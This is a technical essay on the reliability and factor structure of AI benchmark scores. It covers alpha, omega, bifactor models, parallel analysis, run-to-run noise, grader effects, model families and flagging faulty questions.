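Suppose there are two items at each of these levels, and a single ability determines every answer without error. The items in each pair correlate perfectly, but items from different pairs correlate at only 0.20. This is the same pattern as in Test 2, so the one-factor model fails. An analyst would find one factor for the easier items and another for the harder ones, although all the items measure the same ability. Psychometricians call these difficulty factors. Revelle and Zinbarg (2008), in *Coefficients alpha, beta, omega and the glb*, accept that a scale can depend on a single underlying variable and still seem to need several factors, because the ordinary factor model assumes straight-line relationships.

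One remedy is the tetrachoric correlation. It assumes that each right-or-wrong score reflects a continuous, normally distributed variable, and that the test taker solves the item if this variable exceeds a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation estimates how strongly two such variables correlate. In the example above, all these variables would correlate perfectly and the second factor would disappear.

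The assumption of a normal distribution won't always be reasonable. The statistician Udny Yule objected in 1912 that some variables, such as being alive or dead, really have only two values. The estimates are also unstable for very easy and very hard items. If only one model out of a hundred fails an item, every tetrachoric correlation involving that item depends on that one model. Estimates for different pairs of items can also be inconsistent with one another, so that no real set of scores could have produced them all.

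Tetrachoric correlations are useful for finding factors, but they give misleading estimates of reliability. Revelle and Condon simulated 10,000 people answering 14 weakly related right-or-wrong items. The correct reliability, which is the squared correlation between total scores and the underlying ability, was 0.47. Ordinary alpha was 0.48, but alpha calculated from tetrachoric correlations was 0.60. An analyst can avoid this error by converting the fitted correlations back to the scale of the original scores before calculating reliability, as *Exploring the aggregation of four functional measures* did with questionnaires for older adults.

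Another remedy is to fit an item response model to the right and wrong answers. The Rasch model is the simplest, and a common extension gives each item its own slope, which acts as a loading. These models relate ability to the chance of a correct answer with a curve that flattens near 0% and 100%, so differences in difficulty no longer look like extra factors. However, the analyst must assume a shape for the curves and estimate more quantities. With a slope and a difficulty for each item, a hundred items require 200 parameters, which is a lot to estimate from a few dozen AI models. Items that every AI model solves don't help, because they don't distinguish between the models.

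### Counting the factors

The next step is to estimate how many factors are needed to explain the correlations. Analysts usually start with the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance of a weighted sum of the standardized items, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first eigenvalue is the largest variance such a sum can have. The second is the largest variance among sums uncorrelated with the first sum, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the number of items.

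For Cortina's Test 1, the eigenvalues are 1.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. For Test 2, they are 1.9, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.3. The first eigenvalue is the same for both tests, so a large first eigenvalue doesn't show that there is only one factor. The tests differ in the second eigenvalue, which is about twice as large for Test 2.

Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates how many factors a test has by comparing its eigenvalues with those of random data. The analyst generates many sets of random data with the same numbers of test takers and items, and counts a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding one from the random data. For right-or-wrong items, the random data should also have the same pass rates. Parallel analysis is better than the old rule of counting every eigenvalue above 1 as a factor, because chance can easily produce such values. With 50 unrelated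 items and 100 test takers, the largest eigenvalue will typically be about 2.8.

This method can find the two halves of the 1,000-item arithmetic and French benchmark, even though single correlations were too noisy to reveal them. With 100 models, the largest eigenvalue for unrelated items would be about 17, by the same random matrix theory that gives the 2.8 above. The benchmark would produce two eigenvalues of roughly 60, one for each ability.

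Real tests often give less clear results. Revelle and Condon applied parallel analysis to 1,525 people's answers to 16 ability items. It suggested two dimensions when they analysed all of the items' variance and four when they analysed only the variance the items share. The AIMS Lab chapter on AI evaluation recommends this check before anyone reports a single composite score. If a benchmark fails, its developers should report a subscore for each factor or revise the items.

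### Fitting rival models

Parallel analysis estimates how many factors there are, but not how they are related. To find that out, the analyst fits several models and compares how well they reproduce the correlations.

A benchmark might have nine mathematics items, three each on algebra, geometry and probability. If items on the same topic correlate at 0.50 and items on different topics at 0.25, the one-factor model can't reproduce the pattern, but two other models can.

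In a correlated-factors model, each topic has its own factor, and the factors correlate with one another. Here each item has a loading of 0.71 on its topic's factor, and the factors correlate at 0.50. In a bifactor model, every item depends on a general factor and on a group factor for its topic, and all the factors are uncorrelated. Here each item has a loading of 0.5 on each of its two factors, so two algebra items correlate at 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50, and an algebra item correlates with a geometry item at 0.5² = 0.25.

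The two models imply exactly the same correlations, so no amount of data on these nine items could distinguish them. In this case, we can interpret the results as either one general ability with three specialities or three related abilities.

The example also shows that parallel analysis can miss topics when there are few test takers. The eigenvalues are 3.5, 1.25, 1.25 and six of 0.5. With 100 test takers, the second eigenvalue from random data is typically about 1.3, so the analysis could easily miss the topics. With 1,000, it is about 1.1, and the analysis would probably detect them.

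In real data, the models do differ in fit. *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* compared them on a language test with 50 grammar and vocabulary items:

| Model | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.824 | 0.059 |
| Two correlated factors | 0.833 | 0.057 |
| Bifactor | 0.896 | 0.046 |

CFI measures how much better a model fits than one in which no items are correlated, and should be close to 1. RMSEA measures the remaining misfit, allowing for the number of parameters, and should be close to 0. All three models have an acceptable RMSEA, but none reaches the study's CFI threshold of 0.9. The bifactor model fits best and the one-factor model worst. However, the grammar and vocabulary factors correlate at 0.88, and the average loading on the general factor is 0.50, against 0.21 and 0.25 on the group factors. With these loadings, the general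 factor would account for about nine tenths of the variance in total scores that comes from common factors. It would therefore be reasonable to use a single score for the test.

### Why the bifactor model tends to win

The bifactor model has 50 more parameters than the one-factor model in this comparison, and a more flexible model can fit better without being closer to the truth. Research on intelligence usually compares the bifactor model with the higher-order model, in which a general factor influences the items only through the group factors. This restriction makes the ratio of general to group loading the same for all items in a group. The bifactor model lets the ratio vary, so it can also fit small irregularities in the data.

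In *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, Morgan, Hodge, Wells and Watkins measured this advantage by simulation. When they generated data from the higher-order model, the bifactor model still fit better 64% to 72% of the time with 200 test takers, depending on the fit index, and 66% to 83% of the time with 800. A larger sample therefore didn't solve the problem. *Are Fit Indices Used to Test Psychopathology Structure Biased?* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations of psychiatric symptoms, and recommends also judging models by whether their factors make sense and suit the purpose of the study.

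A bifactor model can fit well even when it is wrong. *Why do bi-factor models outperform higher-order g factor models?* (Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) lists three explanations from the literature for this good fit: the bifactor model may be roughly true, the fit indices may be biased, or the data may come from a network of skills that influence one another, with no general factor.

### Leftover correlations and held-out data

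A single fit index can hide a problem that affects only a few items. The analyst should therefore subtract the correlations that the model implies from the observed ones and examine the residuals. For Cortina's Test 2, a model with one factor and equal loadings implies a correlation of 0.30 between every two items. The residuals are 0.40 within each pair of similar items and −0.20 between items from different pairs, which shows where the model fails.

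Novak and Rebernjak (2023), in *Latent structure and reliability*, treat leftover correlations of 0.05 as minor and 0.10 as about the largest that a closely fitting statistical model should have. These limits are for large samples. With 100 AI models and 4,950 pairs of items, chance would push roughly 250 correlations more than 0.20 away from their true values. Patterns are a better guide, such as large leftover correlations concentrated among questions on the same passage or with the same answer format.

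If researchers add a parameter for each large leftover until the model fits, some of the parameters will describe accidents of the sample, so they need to test the final model on new data. They can fit the models to half of the test takers and compare them on the other half, or hide some of the answers in the score table and predict them from the rest. Suppose an AI model solves 90% of the arithmetic items and 30% of the French ones. A one-factor model with equal loadings and difficulties would predict that it gets about 60% of the hidden items right in both subjects, while a two-factor model would predict close to 90% and 30%. An unnecessary factor would not improve the predictions in this way.

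Analysts who predict hidden answers can't tell whether a model has memorized a single question, because its answers to other questions contain no evidence of this. The AIMS Lab chapter points out that analysts need repeated attempts at the same item to find effects such as this, which are specific to one test taker and one item.

### Omega total and omega hierarchical

Once a factor model fits reasonably well, it can show how much of the variance in total scores comes from each source. In a bifactor model, the total score contains the general factor multiplied by the sum of all the general loadings. Since the factor has a variance of 1, it contributes the square of that sum. Each group factor likewise contributes the square of the sum of its own loadings. The items' unique parts are uncorrelated, so their variances simply add:

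var(X) = (sum of general loadings)² + sum over groups of (sum of group loadings)² + sum of unique variances

Omega total is the share of var(X) due to all common factors, which is the sum of the first two terms divided by var(X). Omega hierarchical is the share due to the general factor alone, which is the first term divided by var(X). The two are equal if there is only one factor. In the earlier example of four items with unequal loadings, both omegas were 0.71 and alpha was 0.67.

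In the nine-item mathematics benchmark, each item has a general loading of 0.5, a group loading of 0.5 and a unique variance of 0.5. The general factor contributes (9 × 0.5)² = 20.25. Each group factor contributes (3 × 0.5)² = 2.25, or 6.75 for all three, and the unique variances add up to 4.5. The variance of the total is therefore 31.5, which gives

omega total = 27/31.5 = 0.86

omega hierarchical = 20.25/31.5 = 0.64

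The nine item variances add up to 9, so the covariances account for the other 22.5, and

alpha = 9/8 × 22.5/31.5 = 0.80

If a second benchmark had nine new items on the same three topics, with the same loadings, its scores would correlate with the first benchmark's at 0.86, which is omega total. If the new items were about three other topics and shared only the general factor with the old ones, the correlation would be 0.64, which is omega hierarchical. Omega total is therefore the right coefficient for claims about algebra, geometry and probability taken together, and omega hierarchical is the right one for claims about general mathematical ability. Alpha, at 0.80, slightly underestimates reliability for the first kind of claim and overestimates it for the second.

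The choice between omega total and omega hierarchical also matters when correcting a correlation for measurement error. Suppose the benchmark correlates at 0.40 with success in some job. Revelle and Zinbarg recommend using omega total for the correction if the job depends on several of the factors, and omega hierarchical if it depends only on the general factor. Dividing 0.40 by the square root of the coefficient gives 0.43 with omega total and 0.50 with omega hierarchical.

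Lengthening the benchmark makes the difference more obvious:

| Benchmark | Alpha | Omega total | Omega hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 items, 3 topics | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 90 items, same 3 topics | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 90 items, 30 topics | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 items, arithmetic and French | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |

Adding questions on the same topics cannot raise omega hierarchical above 0.75 here, because the topics' own effects on the total score grow along with the general factor's effect. Spreading the questions over 30 topics makes the top
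 effects largely cancel out. Alpha is nearly the same for the last three benchmarks, although the total score on the last one measures no general ability.

Using real data, Revelle and Condon combine five questionnaire items about emotional stability with five about intellect and openness. Alpha is 0.70 and omega total is 0.76, but omega hierarchical is only 0.17, and scores on the two halves correlate at 0.07. They conclude that the items should not form a single scale. In a simulation of bifactor data, *Reliability Estimation in Multidimensional Scales* likewise found that alpha and omega total overstate how well a total score measures the general factor, unless the general loadings are high and the group loadings are very small.

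### How omega depends on the model

Unlike alpha, which needs only a table of scores, both omegas are calculated from a factor model, so weaknesses in the model affect them too. *Bifactor analysis and construct validity of the five facet mindfulness questionnaire (FFMQ)* requires that the model fit the data well and that its parameter estimates be precise. With only a few dozen test takers, the estimates will rarely be precise enough.

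Even with enough data, reasonable methods can give different values of omega hierarchical. Revelle and Condon got 0.65 for 16 ability questions when they derived the general factor from the correlations between group factors, and 0.75 when they fitted a bifactor model directly. The bifactor model's general factor was nearly the same as one of the group factors from the other method. *Psychometric properties of hierarchical psychiatric symptoms on the general population* also reports somewhat higher values from bifactor models than from a higher-order one.

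With only two groups of items, estimating omega hierarchical requires a further assumption. Suppose that an arithmetic factor and a French factor correlate at 0.50. If both depend on a general factor, the product of their loadings on it must be 0.50, but the loadings could be 0.71 each, or 1 and 0.5. If the two halves contribute equally to the total and are long enough for unique variance to be negligible, omega hierarchical is 0.67 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Software usually assumes equal loadings, and anyone reporting the result should state that assumption.

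### Omega, the greatest lower bound and reliability

Researchers also disagree about whether omega total is the best estimate of reliability. The main alternative is the greatest lower bound, which needs no factor model. If errors are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix of the items is the sum of a true-score matrix and a diagonal matrix of error variances. An algorithm finds the largest total error variance that leaves a possible true-score matrix, meaning one in which no weighted sum of true scores has a negative variance. The bound is 1 minus the ratio of that error variance to var(X).

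Revelle and Zinbarg argue that the name "greatest lower bound" is misleading because omega total is usually higher. In their comparison of nine datasets, omega total was above the bound in six, equal to it in one and below it in two. But this doesn't show that omega total is the better estimate. The bound is the lowest reliability compatible with the covariances, so omega total can't be below it if the factor model reproduces them exactly. In the two datasets where omega total was lower, the fitted model can't have done so.

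A higher value can also be wrong. One of the nine datasets is Sijtsma's artificial six-item test, which has a single factor and equal covariances. The factor's share of the variance is 0.533. Alpha and the greatest lower bound both equal this share, but Revelle and Zinbarg's omega total is 0.561, probably because their procedure fitted more factors than the test contains.

The greatest lower bound tends to be too high when estimated from a sample. Oosterwijk, van der Ark and Sijtsma (2016) warn of this in *Numerical Differences Between Guttman’s Reliability Coefficients and the GLB* for tests with more than ten items and fewer than 1,000 test takers. Almost every AI benchmark fits this description, so omega total from a well-fitting model is the more practical choice, provided the report names the model.

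Sijtsma and Pfadt raise the more basic question of whether a coefficient like omega total is still reliability or "another quantity". Classical reliability measures how repeatable the scores are, while omega total counts stable effects specific to one item as error.

In their reply to commentators, Sijtsma and Pfadt support Eunseong Cho's suggestion of separate names, "classical test theory reliability" and "factor analysis reliability." That seems the right solution. Someone checking whether a leaderboard would look the same if the same questions were run again needs classical test theory reliability, while generalizing to new questions on the same topics requires factor analysis reliability.

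### Three meanings of "one ability"

People who say that a benchmark measures one ability may mean that it has one dominant factor, that it is strictly unidimensional, or that a single ability causes the answers. These claims need different evidence.

A benchmark has a dominant factor if one factor accounts for most of what the items have in common. The mathematics benchmark has one, because its general factor contributes 20.25 of the 27 units of common variance in the total score. A dominant factor is often enough to justify an overall ranking.

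Strict unidimensionality means that one factor explains all of the covariances between items, except for chance correlations. The mathematics benchmark is not strictly unidimensional because items on the same topic share additional correlations. Researchers need something close to strict unidimensionality when they compare models that answered different selections of items. Otherwise, a model could score higher just because it received more algebra items.

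Even perfect unidimensionality doesn't establish the causal claim that a single capacity in the test takers produces their answers. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear when there is no general ability. Suppose test takers have a thousand unrelated elementary skills, and each item draws equally on a random 500 of them. Any two items then share about 250 skills, so if there is no other source of variance, all the correlations between items are close to 0.50. One factor fits these correlations almost perfectly, but it only summarizes many separate skills. Skills that strengthen one another or leaked answers could have a similar effect.

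Conversely, a benchmark may not be strictly unidimensional because some questions share a passage, even when a single ability causes most of the differences between test takers. Sijtsma and Pfadt therefore insist that a well-fitting factor supports an interpretation only if a theory of the attribute predicted that factor.

An experiment can test more directly than another factor analysis whether one ability causes the answers. If it does, and the one-factor model is right, anything that raises that ability should raise the expected score on every item in proportion to the item's loading. Training that improves an AI model's arithmetic but leaves its geometry unchanged can't have worked by raising a general mathematical ability.

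## What changes when the test takers are AI models

In classical test theory, repeated administrations of a test to the same person are hypothetical because the person's memory of earlier attempts can't be erased. An AI model can start each run with no memory of the last one, so evaluators can actually repeat the test as many times as their budget allows. But they still have to choose between repeating the same questions and drawing new ones.

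If each model in the table of six models and four items gave the same answers on every run, another run would reproduce the totals exactly. The reliability of the totals on these four questions would therefore be 1, even though alpha would still be 0.70.

### Where the missing 0.30 comes from

Hoyt derived alpha in 1941 from analysis of variance, which also explains the gap. The 24 scores in the table average 0.54. Model C averages 0.75, which is 0.21 higher, and item 3 averages 0.50, which is 0.04 lower. If only these two averages mattered, we would expect Model C to score 0.54 + 0.21 − 0.04 = 0.71 on item 3. It scored 0, which leaves a residual of −0.71.

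To compare the sources, we square these differences, add them up over all 24 scores, and divide by the degrees of freedom (the number of differences that can vary independently):

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 2.71 | 5 | 0.542 |
| Questions | 0.79 | 3 | 0.264 |
| Residual | 2.46 | 15 | 0.164 |

Alpha compares the residual with the differences between models:

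alpha = 1 − 0.164/0.542 = 0.70

The mean square for models also contains some residual variance, because a model can get a high average if the questions happen to suit it. Subtracting the residual mean square and dividing by the number of items gives the variance due to the models, (0.542 − 0.164)/4 = 0.094. This is the mean covariance between items again, calculated with a divisor of N − 1.

The residual combines run-to-run noise with the interaction between models and questions. This interaction is a model's lasting strength or weakness on a particular question, perhaps because it memorized the answer. Separating the interaction from the noise requires repeated runs, as noted in the AIMS Lab chapter.

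If a model solves a question in four runs out of five, the estimated run-to-run variance for that model and question is 5/4 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.20. If all five runs agree, the estimate is zero. The average of these values over all pairs of models and questions estimates the noise variance in a single run. Subtracting this average from the residual variance gives an estimate of the variance due to interaction between models and questions.

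Here is what the same table, with the same alpha, would mean in three different cases:

| The residual is | Reliability for the same questions, one run | Reliability for new questions, one run | Reliability for new questions, many runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All interaction | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Half interaction, half noise | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| All noise | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The interaction between model and question is part of the true score when the questions stay the same, but measurement error when they are replaced with new ones of the same kind. Alpha estimates the reliabilities in the middle column, so it can't show whether running the benchmark more often would help.

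*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), by statisticians at the US standards institute NIST, makes a similar distinction for the score of a single model. It separates benchmark accuracy, measured on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers the larger population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the work, also compares two sets of reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were more consistent on each question about tables of penguins than on each question about logical fallacies, but their results varied more from one penguin question to another.

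Alpha doesn't count differences in question difficulty as error, because a hard question affects all the models if they all take the same test. The mean square for questions therefore doesn't appear in its formula, though it would matter if each model got its own selection of questions. Counting difficulty as error in the six-model table lowers the reliability from 0.70 to 0.68. The drop would be larger if the questions differed more in difficulty.

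### How much the runs vary

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Most of the uncertainty about a model's score came from the choice of problems, so even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%.

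In their data, treating five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent answers gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the same problems. With suitable intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, run-to-run noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging over runs greatly reduced the total noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores typically need to differ by 11 points to be statistically significant if the analyst ignores that both models answered the same problems. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over many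 runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The two results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues' 14% is for one model's score, where the difficulty of the chosen problems counts as error. Wang compares two models on the same problems, so the difficulty common to both models cancels out, leaving only the interaction between models and problems and the noise. Alpha's residual has the same two parts, so Wang's comparison is the better guide to how much averaging would raise alpha.

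Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, also affects how much scores vary from run to run. On another coding benchmark, Wang found that most of the noise came from run-to-run variation at a temperature of 0.8, but from the choice of questions at 0.2. Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.3.

How many runs to pay for depends on what a new question costs. If we only want to know how well one model would do on new problems, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number is

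runs = √( (run-to-run variance / variance between questions) × (cost of a question / cost of a run) )

On that benchmark, running each problem more than once becomes worthwhile when adding a new problem takes more than about 3.5 times the resources of a single run, and five runs per problem are best when it takes about 88 times. When comparing models, the variance between problems should exclude the difficulty that the models share, so more runs per problem are worthwhile. In either case, two or three runs per problem are enough for a rough estimate of the noise.

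Evaluators who repeat a test should check that each run produces new responses. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had AI judges grade the same answers three times and at first got identical responses 99.8% of the time, because the service was returning stored copies. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't guarantee consistency. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a finding that differences in computing infrastructure alone can produce standard deviations of up to nine percentage points in accuracy at that setting.

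### Adding prompts and graders

Besides the questions and runs, the wording of the prompt could have been different, and so could the grader on open-ended tasks. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and his colleagues set out in their 1972 book, extends the analysis of variance to any number of such conditions, which it calls facets. A first study estimates how much variance each facet and each interaction contributes. The analyst then uses those estimates to predict the reliability of other designs, such as one with fewer questions and more graders.

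If several graders score every answer, the reliability of a model's average score is

V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × question)/q + V(model × grader)/g + V(rest)/(q × g)]

where q is the number of questions and g the number of graders. The term V(model × grader) is the variance that arises because graders favour different models. Only g divides it, so extra questions can't reduce it.

Suppose the four variances are 6, 60, 2 and 60, in the order of the formula:

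| Questions | Graders | Alpha | Reliability for new questions and new graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.76 |

When a single grader scores every answer and likes one model's style, that model's score rises on every question. The items then covary for a reason unrelated to the quality of the answers, which makes alpha too high. Using ten times as many questions brings alpha close to 1, but adding a second grader improves the actual reliability more. Using a single prompt also inflates alpha if its wording suits some models better than others. Both are instances of Brennan's rule that reliability looks too high when a condition that should vary stays fixed.

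Anand measured the reliability of AI judges using 350,000 judgments of answers to four sets of open-ended questions. On MT-Bench, one of these sets, two judges scoring 30 questions were about as reliable as one judge scoring 77, with a reliability of 0.75. With a generic scoring scheme, adding questions could not raise a single judge's reliability above 0.60. That limit applies to judges drawn from a panel of nine, one of them deliberately weak. For the panel's six current judges, the limit was 0.80, so it makes little sense to quote a reliability without naming the judges. When the judges instead picked the better of two answers, the limit rose to 0.99, though a model won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

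Evidence is mixed on how much the prompt affects a model's score. Messing gave models four versions of the prompt for MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. Terms involving the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average score, compared with about 80% for differences between questions. But Messing cites a study in which formatting choices changed accuracy by as much as 76 points. The results probably differ because Messing's versions all had to keep the same task and answer format. Rewording an instruction may therefore matter much less than changing the layout or the form of the answer.

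Messing's percentages also can't be converted directly into a reliability for ranking models. They describe uncertainty in an average score, where differences in question difficulty count as error. A prompt affects a ranking only if it helps some models more than others.

### Which models are in the table

The choice of models can change alpha a great deal, even when the questions, runs, prompts and graders are fixed. If the error variance is 9, scores from a varied set of models with a true-score variance of 225 have a reliability of 0.96, while scores from a set of leading models with a true-score variance of 9 have a reliability of 0.50.

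Statisticians call this range restriction. It can happen even when a benchmark isn't saturated, for example if the leading models all score about 60%. Anand saw the effect in real data. Across the full set, differences between systems accounted for roughly 4% to 19% of the variance in single scores, depending on the question set. Among ten current frontier models, the share was between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four question sets.

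Including a single weak model can hide the problem, because it raises the reliability without making the benchmark any better at separating the leading models. Suppose ten leading models have a true-score variance of 9 and the reliability is 0.50. Adding an old model that scores 40 points below their average raises the true-score variance to 140 and the reliability to 0.94.

Computing alpha from the leading models' rows alone would reveal the problem, but often there are only five or ten of them.

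### Few models, and fewer families

Testing only a few models would make reliability estimates imprecise even if the models were unrelated. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested a handful of models on four safety benchmarks, each under four scaffolds (the software that manages a model's prompts and tools). The generalizability coefficient, which estimates how far the models' positions would hold up under other scaffolds and benchmarks, was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88, so the data were compatible with almost any value.

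Van der Ark's *Standard Errors for Reliability Coefficients* gives a formula for the standard error of alpha that doesn't require normally distributed scores, so it works for items marked right or wrong. In simulations with ten such items and 100 test takers, its confidence intervals contained the true alpha 93.8% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Van der Ark still warns that 100 test takers may be too few for a reliability analysis. The derivation also assumes a simple random sample of test takers, and the models on a leaderboard are far from a random sample. Many are fine-tunes, merges or compressed copies of a few base models, as Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography*.

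For the six-model table, an older method based on the F distribution, which van der Ark also tested, gives a 95% interval for alpha from −0.08 to 0.95. If each of the six models had nine fine-tunes that answered exactly as it does, the table would have 60 rows. Alpha would still be 0.70, but the interval would shrink to roughly 0.55 to 0.80, even though the extra rows contain no new information.

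Alpha itself changes if some models have more copies than others. If Model B has six fine-tunes and the other models have none, alpha falls to 0.60. A base model can therefore change alpha just because many people have fine-tuned it.

Real fine-tunes differ from their base model, so 60 entries from six families provide more information than six independent models, but probably much less than 60. Resampling whole families gives a better interval for alpha than resampling single entries, which would treat ten siblings as independent. The analyst draws families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data, and keeps all the members of each one. The analyst then calculates alpha for that sample, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

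With only six families, this method's interval will still be crude, and often too narrow. A model made by merging two base models belongs to both of their families, so the analyst has to group those families together or leave the merged model out. Even models from different companies share much of their training data. It would be sensible to try more than one definition of a family and report whether the interval changes much.

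Anand's 42 "systems" are 14 models, each with three prompt configurations. This is reasonable for studying configurations, but it doesn't provide 42 independent models.

### Using the scores to find faulty questions

Score tables can also help find bad questions. Most leaderboards rely on the assumption that a model's average score contains all the relevant information about its ability. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, if this assumption holds, the answers should follow the Rasch model, in which stronger models have a better chance on every question. No question should then correlate negatively with the others or with the total score.

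They calculate three statistics for each question:

- its average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions;
- its scalability, which compares its covariances with the other questions to what chance would produce;
- its correlation with the total score.

A low or negative value may mean the answer key is wrong, because strong models then lose a point for the right answer. But it can also occur by chance, so the statistics are useful only for choosing which questions an expert reads first.

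Truong and colleagues applied the method to nine benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, safety and other subjects, using the answers of 40 to 91 models on each. Experts then read the 50 questions on each benchmark with the most suspicious tetrachoric correlations. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of those questions were flawed.

Some of the flaws were in the grading software. On one arithmetic question, it accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Such errors can change rankings substantially. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterward.

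The method worked better with more models and with models from more organizations. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, partly because similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which can hide a faulty question.

### Deleting questions to raise alpha

Even on the benchmark where 84% of the 50 flagged questions were flawed, eight were sound, and the proportion of sound questions among those flagged was higher on the other benchmarks. Deleting every flagged question would therefore remove good ones, which may have something in common. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that questions that depend on different abilities can correlate negatively, and that their method doesn't check whether a benchmark covers its subject properly.

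Suppose a benchmark has nine arithmetic questions and three French ones. Questions in the same subject correlate at 0.40 and questions in different subjects at zero. All twelve are well written. Standardized alpha is 0.79, and a developer who wants a higher value removes whichever question increases it most:

| Questions left | Alpha |
|---|---|
| 9 arithmetic, 3 French | 0.79 |
| 9 arithmetic, 2 French | 0.80 |
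| 9 arithmetic, 1 French | 0.82 |
| 9 arithmetic | 0.86 |

At the start, removing an arithmetic question would have lowered alpha to 0.76, so the procedure deletes a French question every time. The final benchmark has a higher alpha but contains no French questions. If it is still named as a test of both subjects, the deletions have made it less valid.

Anand instead screened questions by how widely models' scores on them vary. In a small pilot, this raised the variance between systems from 0.0027 to 0.70, though the two sets of questions also differed in number. Such screening is useful for ranking models, since a question on which they all score the same can't help rank them. But it also favours questions that separate models for the wrong reasons, such as leaked answers or a peculiar answer format.

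A developer can avoid most of these problems by writing down what the benchmark should cover before looking at the statistics, and by deleting a question only after someone has found a fault in it. If the developer still selects questions by their statistics, they should calculate alpha from the answers of models not used in the selection, preferably models from other families. Otherwise alpha will partly reflect chance patterns in the answers used to select the questions.

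### What to report beside alpha

Benchmark papers often omit information readers need to interpret a reliability. Anand checked 628 papers and found that only about one in five reported whether the evaluation was run more than once. The median improvement in published scores, among those Anand could recover, was 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 5. With a single judge, none of the four question sets could reliably detect a difference smaller than 0.41 points.

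A report that gives alpha for a benchmark should also state:

- which models took the test, how many families they belong to, and the standard deviation of their scores;
- alpha for the leading models alone, if people will use the benchmark to choose among them, and the standard error in score points;
- an interval for alpha, from resampling families;
- the number of runs, prompts and graders, the temperature, and the run-to-run variance;
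- whether the scores are meant to describe these questions or new ones of the same kind;
- which questions the developers deleted, why, and which models' answers they used to decide;
- where to find the score table, with a separate entry for every run.

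## What factor studies of AI capability benchmarks have found

Most factor studies of AI models use a table with one column per benchmark, rather than one per question, to test whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others. Usually they do, and a single factor accounts for most of the differences between models. But this doesn't show that any individual benchmark measures one ability.

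Suppose five long benchmarks are each half mathematics and half French, and skill in one subject is unrelated to skill in the other. Their total scores will correlate almost perfectly, because all five combine the same two abilities in the same proportions. A factor analysis of the totals would find one factor, although every benchmark measures two abilities.

Adding up items into benchmark totals also makes a general factor look much larger. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the variables that has the largest variance. If five benchmarks have 500 items each, and all 2,500 items correlate with one another at 0.05, this component explains 5% of the variance in the items but 97% of the variance in the five totals. Supporting a claim about one benchmark therefore requires the answers to its individual items, which few studies have used.

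### How many factors?

The early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) examined the scores of 591 models on twelve tests. Scores on different tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor explained about 66% of the variance.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, points out that the number of factors a study finds depends on its rule for keeping factors as well as on the data. For example, Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks, relying partly on the old rule of keeping every factor with an eigenvalue above 1.

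Zhu analysed a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026, using the 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks that use tools. Zhu wanted to know whether these "economic" benchmarks measure something the academic ones don't. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance, and parallel analysis, which compares the eigenvalues with those of random data, kept only one factor.

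That result is weak evidence against a second ability, because parallel analysis would have missed a real but modest one. The eigenvalues of twelve benchmarks add up to 12, and the first was 9.53, which left 2.47 for the other eleven. Parallel analysis would have counted a second factor only if its eigenvalue exceeded 1.57, nearly two thirds of the remainder.

Zhu also predicted scores on each economic benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variance in the held-out scores, and scores on three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically significant, so the structural and predictive tests led to different conclusions.

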